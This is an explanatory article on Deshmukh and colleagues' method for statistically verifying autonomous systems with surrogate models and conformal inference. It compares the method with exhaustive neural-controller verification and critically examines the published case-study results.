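# Jyotirmoy Deshmukh on statistical verification of autonomous systems with surrogate models

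## Why verify an autonomous system by sampling instead of checking every behaviour?

Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, drones and automatic insulin pumps combine software with a physical process, and a fault in either can injure people. Verification means showing, before deployment, that such a system meets a stated safety requirement. Engineers do this in two main ways. Exhaustive verification proves that every possible behaviour of a model of the system meets the requirement. Statistical verification uses a sample of runs, usually simulated, to show that another run from the same distribution will meet the requirement with at least a given probability.

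Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Southern California (USC), has worked on both. He received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2010 and was a principal research engineer at Toyota before joining USC, according to the announcement of his talk *Safe Autonomy through Neuro-symbolic AI and Statistical Reasoning* (2025). In 2020 he and his colleagues proposed a statistical method that fits a surrogate model to simulation results and uses conformal inference to bound the model's error. The surrogate takes little compute to run.

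*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method, is about closed-loop systems, in which a controller and the physical process it steers react to each other over time. Some quantities, such as a starting position or a sensor's bias, are uncertain before a run but stay fixed during it. The paper groups these parameters into a single variable θ. Once θ is set, nothing else in the run is random.

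Ideally the designer would show that the system meets its requirement for all values of θ. But even one real-valued parameter has infinitely many values, so no finite series of tests can cover them all. Fan and colleagues also note that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every system. Many particular systems can still be proved to meet their requirements. Fan and colleagues therefore ask the weaker question of whether the system meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − ε when θ comes from a distribution that the user supplies, where ε is a small failure probability that the user chooses.

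### Requirements with a margin

Both traditions need the requirement in a form that a computer can evaluate. Deshmukh's group uses Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time. An STL formula combines simple comparisons, such as "x is below 0.5", using "and", "or", "not" and the time operators "always", "eventually" and "until".

A run either satisfies or violates an STL formula, and its robustness measures by how much. Take the requirement "always x below 0.5" and a run in which x has the values 0.10, 0.35, 0.42 and 0.20. The margins below the limit are 0.40, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.30. Because "always" applies to every value, the robustness is the smallest margin, 0.08. If the third value were 0.55 instead, the robustness would be −0.05, which means the run would narrowly violate the requirement.

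"Eventually" takes the largest value instead of the smallest, "and" takes the smaller of two robustness values, and "not" flips the sign. More complex requirements nest these rules. One example in Fan and colleagues' paper requires x to stay between −0.3 and 0.3 for 8 time units, starting at some moment in the first 2. To score a run, one finds the smallest margin over the 8 units after each possible starting moment, then takes the largest of those margins.

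### How a proof covers every behaviour

Most exhaustive tools for systems with neural network controllers compute reachable sets. The tool starts from the whole set of permitted initial states. It computes a set that contains every command the network could issue for those states, then a set that contains every state the system could reach under those commands during one control period. The next period starts from that result, and the chain of sets is called a flowpipe. Exact sets are usually too complicated to handle, so the tool replaces them with simpler, larger shapes that contain them. If the flowpipe misses the unsafe region, every real trajectory inside it does too. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of states that the system never visits.

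Deshmukh took a different route with Tuncali, Kapinski and Ito in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018). They worked with barrier certificates, which avoid the march through time. Suppose the state x of the system changes according to the equation ẋ = f(x). A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

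1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, the product ∇B(x) · f(x) is negative, which means that B is falling along the system's motion.

If a trajectory begins where B is zero or less, B would have to rise through zero before the trajectory could reach an unsafe state, and the third condition rules that out. For example, let ẋ = −x, let the initial states lie between −1 and 1, and call a state unsafe if its distance from zero is 2 or more. The function B(x) = x² − 2 satisfies the conditions. It is at most −1 on the initial states and at least 2 on the unsafe ones, and where it equals zero its rate of change is −2x², or −4. This proves that no trajectory from these initial states ever becomes unsafe, whereas a flowpipe covers only the time span that the tool has computed.

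The difficulty is finding B and then proving the third condition at every point where B is zero. When f contains a neural network, that proof is hard even for small networks. More generally, exhaustive verification faces three obstacles besides undecidability. First, verifying a neural network on its own is NP-complete, so all known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Second, flowpipes and barrier certificates both require a symbolic expression for f, but many industrial models exist only as simulators that return a trajectory for given inputs. Third, the excess in the oversized sets grows, because each control period starts from a set that is already too large and enlarges it further.

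### What exhaustive tools handled in 2025 and 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, has a category for closed-loop systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools attempted twelve benchmarks in the 2026 round. The table shows selected results for three of the tools.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
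|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proof, 3.2 s | proof, 2.9 s | proof, 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | proof, 412 s | proof, 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, controller trained for robustness | proof, 2.3 s | proof, 22 s | proof, 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no verdict | proof, 67 s | proof, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | proof, 33 s | proof, 3,466 s | no verdict |
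| Spacecraft docking | no verdict | no entry | no verdict |

In the cruise control problem, a lead car brakes suddenly, and for five seconds the car behind must keep a gap of 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons. It acts every 0.1 seconds, so a proof takes 50 rounds of set computation, which tools now complete in seconds.

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the set of initial states into 1,024 smaller boxes and analysed them in parallel, which took almost an hour. Smaller boxes reduce the excess in the flowpipe, but their number multiplies with every uncertain dimension that the tool has to split.

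No tool verified the docking benchmark, although it has simple dynamics and only four state variables. The spacecraft must keep its speed under a limit that depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. CORA's simulated runs look stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach verified a smaller version of the problem, with the range of initial velocities cut in half. The cart-pole benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole, was also difficult in its full form. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and CORA succeeded only after its team shrank the initial ranges to 40% of their width.

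None of the controllers in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. That is partly the organisers' choice, and the report calls for larger networks in future rounds, though the current benchmarks still include unsolved problems. A year later, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same twelve benchmarks and reported essentially the same verdicts. The clearest progress was in speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

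Designers who want a proof can also build a controller that is easier to prove safe. In the navigation rows of the table, CORA verified the robust controller, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times faster than the standard one.

Networks outside a control loop are easier to verify, since the tool has to push a set through the network once instead of hundreds of times. VNN-COMP, the main competition for this task, scored 25 benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tool α,β-CROWN, whose methods CROWN-Reach extends to closed loops, took first place. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the questions about it ranged from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528. At the other end of the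 range was a network with 275 parameters, for which the task was to prove that a controller keeps a simplified quadrotor stable, a problem similar to barrier certificates. The organisers award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deduct 150 for a wrong answer, which suggests how much this community cares about soundness, meaning that a tool never declares an unsafe model safe.

Developers have begun to put large foundation models into vehicles and robots. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) see "severe scalability and specification challenges" in applying formal verification to these models directly. They would keep proofs for the components whose correctness can be specified. Sampling helps with scale but not with specification, because sampled runs must still be scored against a formula.

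### What a sample of runs can establish

Statistical model checking, the older sampling approach, usually treats verification as a hypothesis test. The analyst chooses the failure probability ε and sets limits on two kinds of mistake, accepting a system that fails too often and rejecting one that does not. Those choices determine how many simulations the test needs.

In the simplest version of sampling, an analyst runs the system 59 times, independently, and checks whether every run succeeds. If the system's true success rate is below 95%, the chance that all 59 runs succeed is less than 0.95 to the power 59, or about 0.049. An analyst who sees 59 successes can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of runs succeed. 59 is the minimum number of runs for this claim, because 58 would give 0.051. The 95% confidence describes the procedure, which passes a system with a success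 rate below 95% less than one time in twenty.

The calculation doesn't use the equations of motion or the number of neurons or parameters. The same number of runs, 59, is enough for a pendulum and for a car with a vision network of many millions of weights, as long as someone can simulate the car. This is the main attraction of sampling, and an exhaustive method probably couldn't match it.

Claims of higher reliability require more runs. At the same 95% confidence and with no failures, a claim that 99.9% of runs succeed takes 2,995 runs, and a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about three million. If the analyst decides in advance to tolerate one failure, the original test needs 93 runs instead of 59. A pass-or-fail test also doesn't show how narrowly the successful runs passed or which parameter values are dangerous. Deshmukh's surrogate models use the robustness values to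 recover some of this information.

### Deshmukh's position and the case for proof

Deshmukh sets out his view most fully in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 survey with Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, revised in August 2025. They advocate conformal prediction (also called conformal inference) as a "lightweight alternative" for systems whose learned components are too complex for traditional model-based verification. Exhaustive methods try to check all behaviours, while statistical methods cover only a fraction 1 − ε of them and require far less computation.

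In their slides for a 2025 tutorial, Lindemann and Deshmukh list the existing techniques, including reachability analysis, next to the remarks "scalability issues" and "overly conservative". In the event's announcement, *CPS-IoT Tutorial on Practical Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems* (2025), the organisers call a guarantee practical if the method scales to complex systems, comes with a formal guarantee, and is simple enough for a novice to understand and extend.

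This position replaces strict soundness with a probabilistic kind, in which a bounded share of runs may fail. Deshmukh still uses formal methods. He writes his requirements in temporal logic, and in the abstract of his May 2025 talk he names statistical and formal verification algorithms together as sources of probabilistic guarantees.

The ARCH-COMP results support both complaints on the slides. However, they do not show that a probabilistic guarantee is an adequate substitute for proof, and defenders of proof have good arguments that it is not.

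Sampling can miss rare failures that a proof would have to account for. In the double pendulum benchmark with the more robust controller, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both found a violation by starting from the corner of the initial set where all four state variables have their highest values. If a system's unsafe starting points all lay in such a corner, in the top tenth of each of four ranges, the corner would contain one ten-thousandth of the cases under a uniform distribution, and 59 random runs would miss it more than 99% of the time. The statistical claim would still be true, since well over 95% of runs would succeed, but a fleet making a million trips a day would start in that corner about a hundred times daily.

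A proof also doesn't depend on how likely each operating condition is. The result for the cruise controller holds for every initial gap in the permitted range, whether real traffic spreads evenly over that range or bunches at its dangerous end. Sampling requires at least the ability to draw from the distribution of conditions the system will face, and for a new kind of vehicle nobody may know that distribution yet. Conformal methods work with a distribution of any shape, but they still need samples from it.

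A proof does assume a model, and small modelling choices can reverse the verdict. The fourth ARCH-COMP tool, immrax, treats the controller as acting continuously, while the other three hold each command for one control period. On the single pendulum, the other three proved the requirement and immrax found a violation. The results are consistent because the tools analysed different systems. A simulator is also a model, but it can include details that no tool could handle as equations. Sampling works equally well on runs of the physical system.

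In practice, some tools already combine the two approaches. CORA usually starts by searching for a violation with random simulations, then confirms any it finds with reachable sets, because simulations alone are not sound. NNV, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2025, also computes reachable sets, but its developers have added a method based on conformal prediction for larger networks and inputs. Kaulen and colleagues include the team's caveat that this method offers only probabilistic guarantees.

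## How does the method turn simulations into a guarantee?

Fan and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in April 2020. A conference version, *Statistical Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2022), appeared in Milan in May 2022. A longer journal article, *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024), added a comparison with measures of risk. Xin Qin, Yuan Xia, Aditya Zutshi, Chuchu Fan and Deshmukh wrote all three. The core algorithm did not change between the preprint and the article.

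### From simulations to a margin of error

A surrogate model uses the parameters θ of a run to compute a prediction μ̂(θ) of its true robustness ρ(θ), without simulating the run. Ideally, the designer would know a number δ such that |ρ(θ) − μ̂(θ)| ≤ δ for every permitted θ. Fan and colleagues call a surrogate with this property a δ-surrogate model. With such a model, the designer could prove that the system meets its requirement for every permitted θ where μ̂(θ) > δ.

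Such a bound is hard to establish for a system that exists only as a simulator. The paper therefore defines a weaker object, the (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate model. Its error stays within δ with probability at least 1 − ε when θ comes from the user's distribution. The algorithm for building one has six steps:

1. Draw parameter values independently from the user's distribution.
2. Simulate the system once for each value and compute the robustness of the run.
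3. Split the runs at random into two equal halves.
4. Fit the surrogate to the first half, using any regression method.
5. For each of the K runs in the second half, the calibration data, compute the absolute difference between the predicted and the true robustness.
6. Sort these K errors in ascending order. The margin d is the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(K+1)(1−ε)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

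For a new parameter value θ, the method predicts that the robustness lies between μ̂(θ) − d and μ̂(θ) + d. The claim is that this interval contains the true robustness with probability at least 1 − ε.

Suppose an analyst sets ε = 0.05 and runs 100 simulations, using 50 to fit the surrogate and 50 for calibration. Since 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, which rounds up to 49, k is 49 and d is the second largest of the 50 calibration errors. If d is 0.3 and the surrogate predicts a robustness of 0.7 for a new starting position, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.0. The whole interval is positive, so the analyst expects the run to meet its requirement.

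### Why the margin holds

This procedure is split conformal inference. Deshmukh's group took it from *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016), which builds on earlier work by Vladimir Vovk and others. The proof is short and uses only the ranks of the errors.

The surrogate stays fixed after step 4, so each calibration error comes from an independent draw of θ, as does the error on a new run. All K + 1 errors have the same distribution. If no two are equal, the new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The chance that it is among the k smallest is k/(K+1), which is at least 1 − ε because k is at least (K+1)(1−ε).

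If the new error is among the k smallest of all K + 1, at most k − 1 calibration errors lie below it, so it can't exceed d, the k-th smallest calibration error. Ties can only make this more likely. In the example, the chance that the new error is at most d is 49/51, or about 96.1%.

The bound is also fairly tight. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so if there are no ties, the coverage is below 1 − ε + 1/(K+1), or about 97% in the example. The probability accounts for the random draw of both the calibration runs and the new run.

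The argument fails if the analyst measures the errors on the runs used for fitting. A flexible surrogate can pass exactly through all its training points, which would make the errors there and the margin zero, however badly it predicts elsewhere. Lei and colleagues point out that intervals built from training errors can fall far short of their stated coverage. The original form of conformal inference avoids this problem without holding any data back, but it has to refit the model for every candidate value of the new result, while splitting the runs requires only one fit. The two parts need not be equal, and an analyst with a complicated surrogate may prefer to use more of the runs for fitting.

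The proof does not require the surrogate to be accurate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that coverage holds even when the model fits extremely poorly. A poor surrogate makes large errors on the calibration runs, which increases d and makes the interval too wide to be useful, but coverage stays at least 1 − ε. With fewer runs, a hypothesis test supports a weaker claim about the failure rate, whereas this method usually produces a worse surrogate and a wider interval at the same ε. If there are so few calibration runs that k exceeds K, the margin becomes infinite.

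The basic method wastes some precision. It applies the same d everywhere, even where the surrogate is very accurate. Fan and colleagues mention variants in which d changes with θ as future work. The method also treats errors in both directions alike, although only an overestimate of robustness can make an unsafe run look safe. An analyst who cared only about safety could instead rank the signed errors (prediction minus truth). The same ranking proof would apply, and the lower bound would often be closer to the prediction.

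### From one parameter value to a region

A designer usually wants to know about a whole range of conditions, such as every starting speed between 10 and 20 metres per second. To cover a region of the parameter space, the method finds the surrogate's lowest and highest predictions there, v_min and v_max. Every interval from μ̂(θ) − d to μ̂(θ) + d in the region lies inside the larger interval [v_min − d, v_max + d]. The robustness of a run with θ drawn from the region therefore lies inside the larger interval with probability at least 1 − ε.

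The sign of the interval determines the region's label:

- If v_min − d is above zero, the region is "safe".
- If v_max + d is below zero, the region is "unsafe".
- If the interval contains zero, the region is "unknown".

Suppose two regions each have their own 100 simulations and their own surrogate, and d is 0.3 for both. In the first region, the surrogate's predictions range from 0.5 to 1.4, so the interval is [0.2, 1.7] and the region is safe. In the second, the predictions range from 0.1 to 0.9. Every prediction is positive, but the interval is [−0.2, 1.2], so the region remains undecided.

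A region labeled "safe" may still contain parameter values that lead to a violation. Qin and colleagues warn that the training runs can miss rare unsafe points, in which case the surrogate has no data to make it dip there and v_min is too optimistic. The theorem allows such points as long as a random draw seldom hits them.

### Splitting the undecided regions

An undecided region may contain both safe and unsafe conditions, or it may be safe but have a surrogate too inaccurate to show it. Splitting the region into smaller pieces helps in both cases. The robustness varies less across a small piece, which narrows the gap between v_min and v_max, and a simple surrogate can approximate it more closely, which reduces d. If a new surrogate on one half of the undecided region above had a margin of 0.05 and the same minimum of 0.1, that half would be safe.

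The simplest version of the algorithm picks one parameter at random and cuts the region in half along it. It then draws new parameter values inside each half, runs new simulations, and repeats the procedure. It needs new draws because the ranking argument holds only if the calibration runs come from the same distribution as the run it predicts, which is now the user's distribution restricted to the smaller region. Splitting stops when a region gets a label or when its width in every dimension falls below a limit set by the user. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues marked a region that reached this limit as unsafe if they found a single violation inside it, and as unknown otherwise. "Unsafe" here means only that a violation exists, whereas in the theorem it means that at least 95% of runs fail.

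Halving ignores what the simulations have revealed about where the surrogate is weak. The improved version uses a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns both a prediction and a standard deviation for each θ. It depends on a kernel, a function k(θ, θ′) that specifies how closely the values at two points should vary together. With a single sample of robustness y at θ₁, and a kernel scaled so that k(θ, θ) = 1, the formulas are:

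- prediction at θ: k(θ, θ₁) · y
- variance at θ: 1 − k(θ, θ₁)²

For example, with the common kernel exp(−(θ − θ′)²/2) and a sample with robustness 2 at θ = 0, the prediction at the sample is 2 and the standard deviation is zero. At θ = 1, the prediction is 1.21 and the standard deviation is 0.80. At θ = 3, the prediction is close to zero and the standard deviation is almost 1, because the sample is too far away to be informative. With more samples, matrices replace the single numbers.

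The algorithm looks for the point where the standard deviation is greatest and cuts the region through it along every axis. This gives four new regions with two parameters, and 2ⁿ with n parameters. The preprint also describes cutting where the prediction minus one standard deviation is about zero, since the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions may run nearby. This produced more regions than random halving in the preprint's comparison, and the journal article leaves it out.

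The kernel in the experiments is a dot product plus a noise term. Away from the sampled points, a Gaussian process with this kernel predicts a linear function of the parameters, and its standard deviation over a box-shaped region is always greatest at a corner. Cutting the region at the point of greatest standard deviation would therefore not divide it, so the program presumably chooses its points in some other way, which the papers do not describe.

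When the splitting ends, Fan and colleagues combine the guarantees for the individual safe regions and conclude that a run drawn from all of them together meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − ε. This step is weaker than it looks, because the calibration runs that set the margin also determine which regions are labeled safe. The ranking argument limits the chance that a given region is both labeled safe and then produces a failing run to ε. If ε is 0.05 and a borderline region would be labeled safe for only one in ten possible sets of simulations, its failure rate in those cases could be as high as one half without contradicting the theorem. Repeated splitting also gives borderline areas several chances to be labeled safe by luck.

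### The objection about high dimensions

The ranking argument works equally well for two parameters or two hundred, but splitting scales poorly. Suppose the user's size limit allows the algorithm to halve each parameter's range three times. In the worst case, n parameters produce 8ⁿ regions, which is 64 for two parameters and more than a billion for ten, and each region needs its own simulations. The algorithm labels large safe or unsafe areas early, so the small regions collect along the boundary between them. But that boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so the number of regions needed to cover it still grows exponentially.

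Esposito and Picchiami make this objection in *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, a workshop paper from December 2022. They write that the method "suffers from a combinatorial explosion in high dimensions" because it tries to learn accurate surrogates in subregions. They instead fit one surrogate to the whole parameter space and estimate its average relative error with a Monte Carlo algorithm, which keeps sampling until the estimate is accurate enough. The number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of parameters.

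Esposito and Picchiami tested their method on a simulated water-pumping system. Direct simulation took about 60,600 runs and six hours. The surrogate approach needed 1,000 runs for training and about 4,500 for certification, and finished in 32 minutes. However, they answer a different question by estimating the average value of a performance measure, here how far the water level strays from its target. An average can be acceptable even when a substantial share of runs fails. Their method also gives no result if the surrogate's average error exceeds the permitted error. They left tests on higher-dimensional problems to future work.

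Fan and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2020 and offered the Gaussian process as a remedy. On a two-parameter test problem, it produced 364 regions, about a fifth fewer than the 457 produced by random halving. This only partly solves the problem, because the growth is still exponential. Each cut through an uncertain point still creates 2ⁿ pieces, or 1,024 with ten parameters. In the tests with more than two parameters, every region was safe, so they provide little evidence of how well the splitting works when there is a boundary in many dimensions.

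Simulations take up almost all of the computing time. Qin and colleagues report that fitting a Gaussian process to 100 runs takes about 0.035 seconds and choosing a cut about 0.006 seconds. They suggest running simulations in parallel and reusing the runs from a large region when the algorithm divides it. Running simulations in parallel doesn't affect the guarantee, but reusing runs would need more care, because they helped to decide whether and where to cut and are no longer a fresh sample from the smaller region.

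### What the proof assumes

Conformal inference has a reputation for needing almost no assumptions, but the full method relies on four conditions:

- The runs are independent draws from one distribution. The ranking argument would also work under a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which Lindemann and colleagues define as a joint distribution that stays the same when the runs change places.
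- The user can sample from the distribution of the parameters. The guarantee applies to new runs from that distribution and no other.
- The simulator is deterministic once θ is set, though the ranking argument doesn't need this. If each run had its own independent noise, the pairs of parameters and robustness values would still be independent draws, and the probability would cover the noise as well.
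- The bounds on the surrogate's extremes are sound. The computed v_min must not be higher than the surrogate's true minimum over the region, and v_max must not be lower than its true maximum.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook and can be hard to meet, because finding the minimum of a complicated function is difficult. If an optimiser stops at a local minimum above the true minimum, v_min will be too high and the algorithm may label an undecided region safe. A conservative estimate avoids this error but widens the interval. For a neural network surrogate, Fan and colleagues suggest computing the bounds with range-analysis tools, which verify networks exhaustively. These tools are much easier to apply to the surrogate than to the original system, because the surrogate can be small and is not part of a control loop. Bounds for a linear surrogate are even easier to compute, because its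 extremes over a box lie at the corners. For Gaussian processes in general, the papers leave guaranteed bounds to future work.

None of the four conditions concerns what is inside the system. The algorithm uses only the parameter values that go into each run and the robustness that comes out, and the proof compares only the sizes of the resulting errors. A neural network controller therefore needs no extra step in the proof. Qin and colleagues write that their approach "does not reason about the LECs themselves", meaning the learning-enabled components. But if the network's decisions change abruptly with small changes in θ, the robustness becomes a jagged function that a simple surrogate fits badly, so the margins widen and more of the parameter space stays undecided.

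## What did the tests find, and what does "95%" mean?

Fan and colleagues tested the method on simulations of four systems: a car on a hill, a lane-keeping controller, an F-16 fighter and an artificial pancreas. They set ε to 0.05 throughout and ran 100 simulations per region, or 10 for the pancreas. The table shows what percentage of each parameter space received each label.

| System and requirement | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
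|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car: reach the goal within 10 time units | 88.72 | 11.28 | 0 |
| Lane keeper: heading error stays within 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeper: sideways error stays below 0.025 from time 2 onward | 77.23 | 21.97 | 0.80 |
| F-16 level flight: angle of attack stays at or below 35° | 67.18 | 32.81 | 0 |
| F-16 pull-up: pitch rate stays at or below 120° per second | 43.52 | 56.09 | 0.40 |
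| F-16 ground collision avoidance: altitude never below zero | 3.91 | 96.09 | 0 |
| Pancreas, two meals: glucose stays at or below 155 mg/dL | 45.45 | 54.55 | 0 |
| Pancreas, two to five meals: glucose stays at or below 170 mg/dL | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The mountain car has a weak engine and must first roll backwards to gain enough momentum for the climb. Its uncertain parameters are its starting position and velocity. The lane keeper is a neural network trained to steer by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It starts each run with random errors in sideways position and heading.

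The F-16 model has 13 state variables and uses tables of wind-tunnel data. For the pull-up test, Fan and colleagues changed the controller's settings to produce violations. In level flight, a single linear controller is used for altitudes from 500 to 65,000 feet, which causes the aircraft to stall in part of that range.

They also used the mountain car to compare ways of splitting. The Gaussian process produced 364 regions, random halving produced 457, and cutting near the predicted boundary produced 481. The safe share stayed between 88.7% and 89.2%, so the choice of method affected the number of simulations much more than the result. Each region had 100 simulations of its own, so even the method with the fewest regions needed at least 36,400.

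### The poor match on ground collision avoidance

To check the labels, the group simulated a dense grid of parameter values and treated the results as ground truth. The match was worst for ground collision avoidance, in which the F-16 dives and an autopilot has to level the wings and pull up. The algorithm marked 96.09% of the space unsafe. In the ground truth, robustness rises and falls repeatedly as the parameters change.

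Fan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the interval "errs on the side of safety" in such a case. In the 2024 article, Qin and colleagues explain instead that most of the points have negative robustness, and the surrogate fits those at the expense of the rest. They suggest running more simulations per region or using a different surrogate, such as a deep neural network.

This explanation seems incomplete. A surrogate that fits badly should make large calibration errors, which widen the interval and lead to the label "unknown". But at the size limit, a single known violation was enough for the label "unsafe". That rule would label a whole area unsafe even if it contained a mix of safe and unsafe points, which would explain why nothing remained unknown. The mistake is on the cautious side, but a designer who trusted the map would conclude that the autopilot almost never works.

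### Too few runs for a guarantee

Only the pancreas tests have published ground-truth figures. They use the Simglucose simulator to model an adolescent with type 1 diabetes whose meals vary in time and size. In the two-meal test with the 155 limit, the algorithm marked 54.55% of the space unsafe, close to the ground truth of 52.47%.

With the limit at 170, the algorithm labeled the whole space safe for two, three, four and five meals. The preprint gives the true unsafe share as 0%, 1.2%, 4.7% and 6.6%, respectively. The first three figures are compatible with the label, because "safe" allows up to 5% of runs to fail. The five-meal figure exceeds 5%, so it contradicts the label if the parameters are uniformly distributed and the ground truth is accurate. The 2024 article omits the ground truth for three to five meals and gives the limit in those tests as 155.

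The wrong label may be due to too few simulations. Ten runs per region leave five for calibration, and at ε = 0.05 the formula sets the margin to the sixth smallest calibration error. There are only five errors, so the margin is infinite and the region should stay unknown. Lindemann and colleagues give the rule that a finite margin requires K ≥ (1 − ε)/ε calibration runs. That is 19 at 95%, or 38 simulations in total with an equal split, and 999 at 99.9%.

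The paper does not explain how the program computed a finite margin. The program may have pooled runs from several regions, or it may have used the largest available error, which guarantees only 5/6 (83%) coverage with five calibration runs. Ten runs can also easily miss a problem of this size. If 6.6% of runs fail, ten random runs will all succeed about half the time.

Both the preprint and the article state that the method can provide the required guarantee "with any number of samples". With fewer than 19 calibration runs, this is true only because the interval is infinite and so always contains the answer. With 19 or more, the claim is reasonable, since using fewer runs generally widens the interval without changing the stated probability.

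### Comparison with measures of risk

Qin and colleagues also compared their labels with two risk measures from finance, treating negative robustness as a loss. Value-at-risk (VaR) at the 95% level is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below in at least 95% of runs. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 5% of runs.

Suppose 95 of 100 runs have a robustness of 0.2 or slightly more, and the other five have 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.7. VaR is then −0.2, which corresponds to a robustness of 0.2, so the system looks safe. The worst five runs have an average robustness of −0.2, so CVaR is 0.2 and the system looks unsafe. Unlike VaR and the conformal interval, CVaR accounts for how severe the rare failures are.

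The next table shows how often a risk measure contradicted a region's conformal label. The lower bounds on robustness matter for "safe" labels and the upper bounds for "unsafe" ones.

| Runs per region | VaR, lower bound | CVaR, lower bound | VaR, upper bound | CVaR, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.7% | 71.4% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 4.9% | 46.4% | 29.0% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 10.1% | 27.7% | 26.0% |
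| 100 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The article reports a maximum disagreement of less than 5%, but that is correct only with 100 or more runs per region. The 71.4% figure is five regions out of seven. With five runs per region, the algorithm stopped after 7 to 31 regions, compared with more than 2,300 at 100 runs. With an infinite margin, it would have kept splitting regions down to the size limit, so the program probably used a finite margin here too and labeled large regions on very little evidence.

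Agreement on the label is also a weak test. At 100 runs or more, the risk value for the lower bound fell outside the conformal interval in about a quarter to a third of the regions, usually without changing the label. The risk value is not a ground truth either, because Qin and colleagues estimate VaR as a percentile of the sampled robustness values, without correcting for small samples. Their printed formula for CVaR adds up VaR over levels from 0 to 0.95, but the average of the worst 5% requires the levels from 0.95 to 1. If the program followed that formula, the CVaR columns do not measure the worst runs.

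### What the 95% averages over

The 95% is marginal coverage, which is an average over random draws of both the calibration runs and the new run. But an analyst usually calibrates once and then relies on the resulting margin for many new runs, and that margin's true coverage may be above or below 95%.

With 50 calibration runs, the margin d is the second largest error. Let q be the value that 95% of all possible errors fall below. Then d is smaller than q exactly when at least 49 of the 50 calibration errors are below q. If the errors have a continuous distribution, the chance of this is 0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹, or about 28%. So more than a quarter of calibration sets give a true coverage below 95%.

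The coverage follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(49, 2), with a mean of 96.1%. About one calibration set in twenty gives a coverage below 91%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives poor coverage. More data narrows the distribution, but some of it still lies below 95%. With 1,000 calibration runs, nearly half of all sets still give a coverage below 95%, though fewer than one in a hundred give one below 93%.

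Lindemann and colleagues describe how to check the theory by repeating the whole procedure many times, each time with new calibration data and one new run, and counting how often the margin holds. In their example of a robot with noisy sensors, average coverage over 500 repetitions was between 94.7% and 96.3%, depending on the amount of calibration data. Testing several hundred new runs against each calibration set also shows how much coverage varies between sets. The 2020 and 2024 case studies include no such check.

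The survey also gives a correction for analysts who want a guarantee about the calibration set they actually have. They choose a second failure probability β, the chance that the calibration data turn out to be misleading. In the rule for the margin they then replace 1 − ε with

1 − ε + √(ln(1/β) / 2K).

The extra term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from its expected value. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits this result to Vovk. The bound is conservative because it holds for every distribution. With ε and β both at 0.05, a finite margin requires about 640 calibration runs. A second formula in the survey, designed for small ε, reduces this to about 340.

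Working directly with the Beta distribution requires only 59 calibration runs, if d is the largest error. The simplest pass-or-fail test needs the same number, so the surrogate does not reduce the runs needed for this stronger kind of guarantee. Fitting the surrogate takes additional runs, but it provides a map of robustness. The main tests used 50 calibration runs per region, slightly fewer than needed. Even with the largest error as the margin, they would have had a 7.7% chance of falling short of 95% coverage.

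Marginal coverage averages over the parameter values too. Fan and colleagues note that 95% coverage at every single θ would be a much stronger property and hard to achieve without further assumptions. Because their simulator is deterministic, a given starting position either always meets the requirement or never does. So the 95% is a share of starting positions, and the ones that fail may all lie close together.

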